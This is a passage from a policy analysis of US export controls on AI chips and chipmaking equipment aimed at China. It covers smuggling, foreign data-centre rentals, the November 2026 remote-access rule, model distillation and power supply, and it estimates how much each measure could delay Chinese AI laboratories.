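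An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked to supply data very quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory side by side and joins them with thousands of tiny wires.

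A country that wants to make its own AI chips has to master all of these steps, because a shortage at any one of them limits the number of finished chips. China has no comparable way to cut off an American project's chip supply, since it does not lead at any of these steps, though it dominates the supply of some raw materials.

### Why an equipment ban takes longer

A ban on chip sales can affect a project within months, when the next shipments fail to arrive. A ban on chipmaking equipment works much more slowly, because a foundry can keep using its existing machines for years. The ban mainly stops the foundry from expanding or moving to finer circuits. Production also takes time. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it.

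The long-term effect can still be large. Epoch AI expects that SMIC won't be able to print circuits finer than the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

A ban on servicing would reduce chip output sooner than a ban on new machines. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and without both, a foundry's output could fall within months.

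### American controls since 2022

US rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Date | Change | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 and links to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second; equipment for processors of about 16 nanometres or finer |
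| October 2023 | Wider controls on chips | TPP of 4,800 at any link speed, and less for densely packed chips |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | All types then in production |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Chips with fast memory or links, even if their TPP is low |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | None |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |

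Nvidia designed new products to stay within each limit. After October 2022 it sold Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower links between chips, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these versions. When the 2023 rules restricted them too, Nvidia introduced the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

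The rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this requirement still applies, even though the bureau has decided not to enforce a worldwide rule from the last days of the Biden administration.

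### The decision to license the H200

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is more than three times the 2022 limit.

The new rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with a review of each application. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the main conditions. An American laboratory must test each shipment, and the exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. The total processing power of a product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers. If Americans had bought a million H200s, for example, China could buy up to 500,000. The seller must also make sure that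 military users and blacklisted companies do not get access to the chips, even over a network.

The US government collects its 25 percent as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits, so they still face a presumption of denial.

This arrangement weakened the controls as a signal. If a government takes a share of the revenue from each chip, the buyer has little reason to believe that the government sees the buyer's AI projects as a threat to its own survival.

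### What reached China in 2026

Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that, as of August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

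By November, Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Beijing had become the main obstacle by restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any, and did not explain why.

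These figures are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs about $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, some may have come through other sellers, or the estimate may be too high.

Beijing's refusal shows that a government can value self-sufficiency more than extra computing power, at least in ordinary times. Beijing might decide differently if it thought one of its projects was close to lasting dominance.

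### Bills in Congress

Congress is close to tightening the controls again, through three bills that are not yet law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed.

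The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported chips are tracked or counted. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules. Its sponsors softened it during negotiations, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned outright from servicing them.

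The Blackwell ban would change little in the short term, because officials already refuse these sales. It would mainly stop a president from trading the chips for something else. That would make the controls more credible, but also make it harder to offer Beijing chips in return for stopping a dangerous project.

The tracking requirement might come too late to affect a fast project. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the bill mentions "periodic" audits but does not require surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for a visit.

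### China's computing power under the controls

About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's largest sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

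The controls probably explain only part of this difference, because American companies also have more money to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but that these will equal only 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimated range.

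High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that few of the chips Huawei produces this year will have Chinese-made HBM.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 AI chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
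| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided, it would reach only about 11 percent. These forecasts depend on how quickly CXMT expands. They also compare theoretical processing power, which overstates Huawei's performance because its software is less mature. Huawei does somewhat better on memory speed, which matters more for some of the work of running models.

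### Smuggling

Smugglers have made up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that they brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many each sold. Both methods involve a lot of guesswork. The authorities might detect anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of diverted chips.

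Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

A single smuggling operation can be large enough to supply a serious project. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though some may not have reached China. Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. Dealers reportedly brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the few months of 2025 when Washington was blocking H20 exports.

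### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Public rankings can show a small gap in scores, but this does not translate directly into months, and the rankings leave out models that companies have not released. The website *US vs China*, for example, cites a Stanford report that puts the best Chinese model only 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023.

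The difference in computing power could roughly account for a lag of about seven months. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China. At the growth rates used earlier for the delay formula, a project with a seventh of its rival's computing power would be six to ten months behind. The match could be a coincidence, because laboratories hold different shares of their country's chips, and Chinese companies also save time by copying American methods and distilling American models.

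### Whether the controls slow China or push it forward

Supporters of the controls argue that the shortage limits both the models China can train and the number of people who can use them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes this case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes the H200 decision and argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. The clearest example is DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese buyers have also paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese chips were good enough.

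Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and to use chips more efficiently. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* how Chinese companies learned to serve more users with each chip, for instance by processing many requests together. Epoch AI adds that Chinese laboratories that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which helps Huawei improve it. The consultancy Futurum forecasts in *Escape Velocity* that China will stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028, much sooner than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

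It is unclear how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips even without the controls, by restricting American ones. Beijing did limit imports of the H20 and H200 after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, which supports this argument. But Beijing might have been less determined to replace American chips if Washington had never cut off the supply.

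Huawei's output in 2027 should provide better evidence of whether the controls work, because its stockpile of foreign memory will be gone. If production stalls, the controls are working and the stockpile had been hiding their effect. If it keeps doubling, China is replacing foreign suppliers faster than Epoch AI expects. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly output to grow from about 25-fold to 100-fold by 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Chinese models are still about seven months behind by then, computing power matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

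To test whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient, researchers could compare Chinese and American models that reached the same capability at about the same time, and see which needed less computing power. They would need training records that most companies keep secret, and would have to account for distillation.

Both sides could be right, because the controls could leave Chinese laboratories short of chips in the 2020s and also help create a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. That later industry would be a serious drawback for a government that wants a permanent lead, but would matter much less to one trying to delay a single dangerous project by a year.

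### Stockpiling and a sudden cutoff

A buyer who expects a ban can stock up before it starts. Stockpiled AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, but this costs the buyer less than being unable to buy any. The 10 million stacks of foreign memory were enough for one to two million Huawei chips, so advance buying kept Huawei's production going for about two years after the controls began. Buyers have similar warning of the bills now before Congress. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers were adding them to the defence bill, and the MATCH Act would give allies another five months after it passed.

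A sender can avoid this by acting without notice, but a sudden cutoff would add little to the controls on China because so few chips now arrive legally. The table gives a rough estimate of what a complete cutoff at the start of 2026 would have achieved if it had also ended smuggling. The estimate assumes that smuggling would have continued at about its 2025 rate without the cutoff, and it leaves out rented chips and those from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

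| Chinese computing power, in millions of H100-equivalents | With 2026 sales | If all 10 approved buyers had received 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| In China at the end of 2025 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Licensed H200s | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Total after a complete cutoff | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Delay from the cutoff | 1 to 1.5 months | 2 to 3 months |

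The lower delay estimates use the illustrative growth rates from earlier, and the higher ones account for the slower growth of China's computing power. If smuggling had continued, ending the licensed sales alone would have caused a delay of only about a week. Beijing could also have replaced all the lost chips by letting in the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong, which the United States could not have recalled with a new ban.

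Washington could therefore gain more from stopping smugglers than from refusing more licences. It could also try to reduce Huawei's production. If allied companies stopped servicing the machines in Chinese foundries, and that halved Huawei's output for a year, China would lose about 440,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as smugglers brought in during 2025.

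## Foreign data centres, host countries and access to rival models

A laboratory can train a model on chips outside its country by sending its code and data over a network to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and downloading the trained model. It can also learn from a rival's model by asking it questions over the internet. Import bans affect neither activity. To stop them, a sender has to regulate foreign companies, win the help of the governments that host them, or get its own AI developers to refuse some customers.

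### The foreign direct product rule

American law can reach foreign chipmakers because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software. The foreign direct product rule applies to goods made abroad with certain American technology, or in a factory whose essential equipment depends on it. If such goods are going to a country, company or use that the rule covers, the seller needs an American export licence.

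Suppose a company in Beijing designs an AI chip and a Taiwanese foundry makes it with American etching machines. Even if the chip contains no American parts and never passes through the United States, the foundry needs an American licence to send it to Beijing. American inspectors cannot stop the shipment at a Taiwanese port. However, Washington can fine the foundry or cut it off from the machines, spare parts and design software it needs to serve its other customers, and few foundries would risk that for one order.

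The foreign direct product rule is decades old, but the United States first used it against a leading technology company in 2020, by extending it to chips designed by Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and stopped shipping in September. The United States applied the rule to advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. It added chipmaking equipment in December 2024, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

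### Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese controls

The United States also wanted allied governments to adopt controls. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019, so ASML has never delivered such a machine to China.

When the United States restricted exports of its chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it had no agreement with the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies could have taken over some of the lost sales. The three governments reached one in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands followed in September with licences for the most advanced of ASML's older type of lithography machine. Chinese foundries stocked up in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose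 from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third.

American officials reportedly warned the Dutch and Japanese governments in 2024 that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to the equipment makers ASML and Tokyo Electron. When Washington extended the rule that December, it exempted countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. An ally could therefore keep formal control over its companies' exports if it restricted roughly what Washington wanted. The MATCH Act now before Congress would offer allies a similar choice.

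American rules applied directly to TSMC in Taiwan. After one of TSMC's chips turned up in a Huawei processor in 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list in June 2025.

The Dutch equipment controls came 11 months after the American ones, even though the two countries are close allies. A sender would probably be too late if it waited until it discovered a dangerous project to agree with its allies on what each would restrict.

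### What Washington asked of the Gulf states

The Gulf states do not make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, but they have the money and energy to run very large data centres. Since 2023 the United States has required licences to sell them advanced chips, mainly to keep the chips and their computing power away from China.

The leading Emirati AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security assurances backed by the US and Emirati governments. Later that year the United States created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The host government had to promise that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved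 sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions.

In these deals the Gulf states gave up Chinese partners in return for chips they could not get elsewhere. The approach works only while the sender has something the host wants more than the target's business.

### Why Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy

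Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network. The bureau repeated this view in 2014.

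The chips had to belong to someone else, because selling them to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already required a licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the bureau's May 2026 guidance on this requirement let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

Renting chips abroad became a large part of China's supply of computing power. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an IFP estimate that rented chips provide 23 percent of that supply in 2026 and could provide 32 percent by 2027. About two-thirds of this rental demand is in Southeast Asia. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, relays a *South China Morning Post* figure of about 1 million rented H100-equivalents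 in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The two estimates for 2026 are consistent. On the figures used earlier, China would have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at home by the end of the year, so rented chips would make up about 22 percent of the total.

A single deal could supply thousands of chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that Tencent will use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia through the British company Nscale.

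Moonshot's Kimi K3 model brought the practice to US officials' attention. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the model's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, US officials were mapping how Chinese companies rented such chips.

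### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply the chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not treat computing power itself as an export, and it leaves the older opinions partly in place.

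| Situation | Requirement | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying chips to a data centre anywhere that gives such companies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total | Licence, which officials consider case by case | Recommendation systems for shops and social media |
| Data centre that already provided this much before the rule | Licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 | Unclear for recommendation systems |
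| Supplying advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, whoever the final customer is | Companies with US headquarters, if the exporter files reports |

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. KIberblick gives a similar figure of 750, or about 330 of the newer B200. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. Even if a GB300 counted for no more than a B200, Tencent's 6,000 chips would be about 18 times the limit.

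DeepSeek's V3 model illustrates what a laboratory could train below the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train it in 2024, on chips with the same TPP as the H100. The same run would take about five months on 760 of these chips. But if a laboratory had increased its training compute fivefold a year since then, its current run would take about ten years on the same chips. Rented clusters below the limit are therefore useful for experiments and small models, but not for training a frontier model.

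Morrison Foerster describes several provisions meant to stop operators from getting around the limit. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips. The rule still covers servers assembled abroad, no matter how small a share of their value comes from American chips.

Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. The penalty is less definite for existing providers that carry on without a licence, which risk "future export restrictions". That risk matters much more to an operator that wants to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

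Under the case-by-case review, officials could license an online retailer and refuse a laboratory they feared, or approve the laboratory's rental only if it accepted inspections. Nothing in the rule suggests that they intend to do so. Its stated justification is the risk that Chinese models could help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. The rule refers to AI throughout as "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term under an executive order, so the wording does not mean that Washington has accused Beijing of trying to build superintelligence.

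The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. Beijing could read the involvement of the Treasury and the Council as a sign of high-level attention, but their role also makes it less clear which officials could promise to lift the rule.

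### Data-centre operators look for new customers

Some companies had begun to pull back before the rule appeared. Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). In Malaysia, bankers said that about half of financing deals for planned data centres had stalled by mid-November, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

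After the rule took effect, operators across Asia tried to sell the capacity they had meant for Chinese customers to buyers in the United States and Western Europe. Stan (2026) reports figures from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, after rising steadily for a year. Meanwhile, a server containing these chips cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, China.

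Falling rents outside China and high prices inside it are consistent with the rule separating the two markets, but the evidence comes from one company's index over less than a month. New orders for B300s still take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so there is no general glut. If American companies rent the capacity, the rule will also have shifted computing power from Chinese laboratories to their rivals. That would suit a sender that wants a lead, but not one that fears the technology no matter who builds it.

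### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has more to lose than most host countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45 percent of Malaysia's live data-centre capacity has links to China.

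Malaysia's government chose to comply. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should follow the American rules and that his ministry would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the requirements were clear. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia advised operators not to host or serve them, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The government is also considering a law that would let officials monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

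Johari was more cautious, saying Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules and asking to see shipping documents before he acted.

Compliance makes economic sense for Malaysia. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China. Malaysia's data centres also depend on American chips, and Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. But the rule could be expensive. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize. A host government facing losses on that scale has good reason to enforce the rule's literal terms and investigate little beyond them.

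### How much the rule could delay Chinese laboratories

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would then not appear until mid-2027.

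The delay formulas used earlier make this plausible. At the illustrative growth rates, a one-off delay of six months corresponds to a laboratory losing between half and about 70 percent of its compute, depending on how much its algorithmic progress also relies on chips. A company that relied on foreign data centres for its best model could well lose that much. But if every later interval also lasted a year, the rule would have halved Moonshot's pace, which would do far more damage than one late model.

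These expectations come from anonymous sources, who may have had reasons to exaggerate. They also concern a complete loss of foreign computing power, but the rule still allows rentals below the limit and leaves room for licences. Moonshot has also asked about European data centres as an alternative, mainly for running its models but also for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The limit applies worldwide, so it would cover rentals in Europe too.

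The same formulas give a much shorter delay for China as a whole, five to ten weeks if it lost the 23 percent of its computing power that it rents abroad. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could replace about 60 percent of the rented computing power, and if Beijing let them in and gave them to Moonshot, the company might not fall behind at all.

### How laboratories copy a stronger model

To distil a rival's model, a laboratory sends it many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. For example, a laboratory that wants a model to repair software could train it on the stronger model's solutions, instead of paying engineers to write thousands of them or letting its own model try each task many times and rewarding the successes. This saves the cost of experts and much of the computing power needed for trial and error. If the rival's model shows its reasoning, the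 new model can learn the intermediate steps too.

American developers try to stop this in several ways. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and shows users a summary. Since 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. Both look for accounts that don't behave like those of ordinary customers. The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate.

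Copiers adapt to these defences. According to the advisory, Chinese companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software automatically switches to another route when the model's developer blocks one. They also test the answers they receive for signs of tampering. Model developers cannot simply degrade their answers to every suspicious request, because some of these requests come from paying customers with unusual needs.

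### The delay to GLM-5.5

Z.AI, which the United States blacklisted as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One of Reuters' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused a delay. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

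On this account, the safeguards had contributed to a delay of a month or two. The longer delay was still a forecast, and it depended on the remote-access rule. Large training projects often run late for technical reasons, and a model the size of GLM-5.5, planned at about 3 trillion parameters, is difficult to train in any case. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI could keep improving without the larger model and with less American help.

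Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A block by two developers therefore does little if comparable models from others remain accessible. No one can cut off access to a model that is free to download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the advisory lists among the models Moonshot distilled.

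### Competing views of how far distillation explains Chinese progress

The American agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, emphasized other causes in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. He said limited computing power and capital, along with Beijing's priorities, had led Chinese companies to focus on efficient models, wider use of AI, and its integration into the physical world. Z.AI's account of GLM-5.4 fits this description, although the agencies also accuse the company of having distilled billions of tokens from an OpenAI model by mid-year.

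The number of tokens taken shows that the copying was extensive, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. Distillation may also have improved some skills, such as programming, more than others. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind as American developers tighten their safeguards. But the remote-access rule took effect just as the safeguards were improving, so researchers will struggle to separate their effects.

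Because distillation mainly helps followers, China could do very little to slow the leading American project by closing its own models to American users.

### Hidden customers and divided work

The remote-access rule relies on suppliers and operators to find out who their customers are, which can be difficult even when nobody breaks the law. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company now on the Entity List, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. An inspector who knew only who owned the building would not have known that Alibaba was using it.

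Garcia Herrero could not identify every tenant when estimating how much data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia serves China. Known owners and tenants suggest 32 percent, but the share could be as high as 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. For *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), the research group C4ADS used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. Such work can take months. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, because Washington otherwise cannot know how China uses rented chips.

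A laboratory could also divide its work among several operators. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 7,000, more than nine times the limit, and each operator would stay below the limit as long as it had few other Chinese customers. Chips in ten separate places are poorly suited to a single large training run, which requires them to exchange results constantly. But they can run finished models, produce training data and test ideas in small experiments. As AI systems take over more research, that work becomes more valuable, and the limit does less to slow a project.

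Another gap may lie within the United States. The Commerce Department has few tools to restrict remote access to data centres on American soil, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The November rule addresses overseas data centres and does not appear to change this.

### Losing sight of the rival's work

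Rented computing power gives the sender information as well as a means of pressure. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open partly to see what Chinese technology companies were doing and to preserve leverage for later. An American cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it might notice that a laboratory had started a very large training run even without reading the customer's data.

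If the laboratory moved that work to China, the sender could no longer see it or switch it off. American intelligence would have to rely on satellites, informants and purchase records. The move would probably also make the laboratory less efficient, since it would have to use Huawei's chips or compete for a limited number of Nvidia's.

A sender worried about a dangerous project might therefore do better to keep some access open and threaten to close it. It could license the rental of chips on condition that the operator reports large training runs, and end the licence if the laboratory refuses inspectors. A determined laboratory would keep its most sensitive work at home from the start, so the reports could miss the project that mattered most. The threat would still have some force while the laboratory needed the rented chips for other work. A laboratory that has already moved its work home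 may not want the access back.

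## Electricity and power equipment

A laboratory that moves its work home still needs electricity there, and its largest sites can use more than a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at an Amazon site, so New Carlisle may draw more than 1,200 megawatts at its peak, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, often based on photographs of cooling equipment, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

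The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. A project of this size that cannot get enough power will be unable to run all the chips it has bought.

### Who can refuse power

A government can refuse a grid connection to any site on its own territory, including one owned by a foreign company. Colgan and colleagues found that cutting off a site that is already running is harder, even for American officials at home. A host government with broad emergency powers might manage it, because its police could also stop fuel deliveries to the backup generators.

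A rival abroad has no such authority. Without sabotage, it can only withhold fuel or equipment, or persuade a host country to act against a site the project uses.

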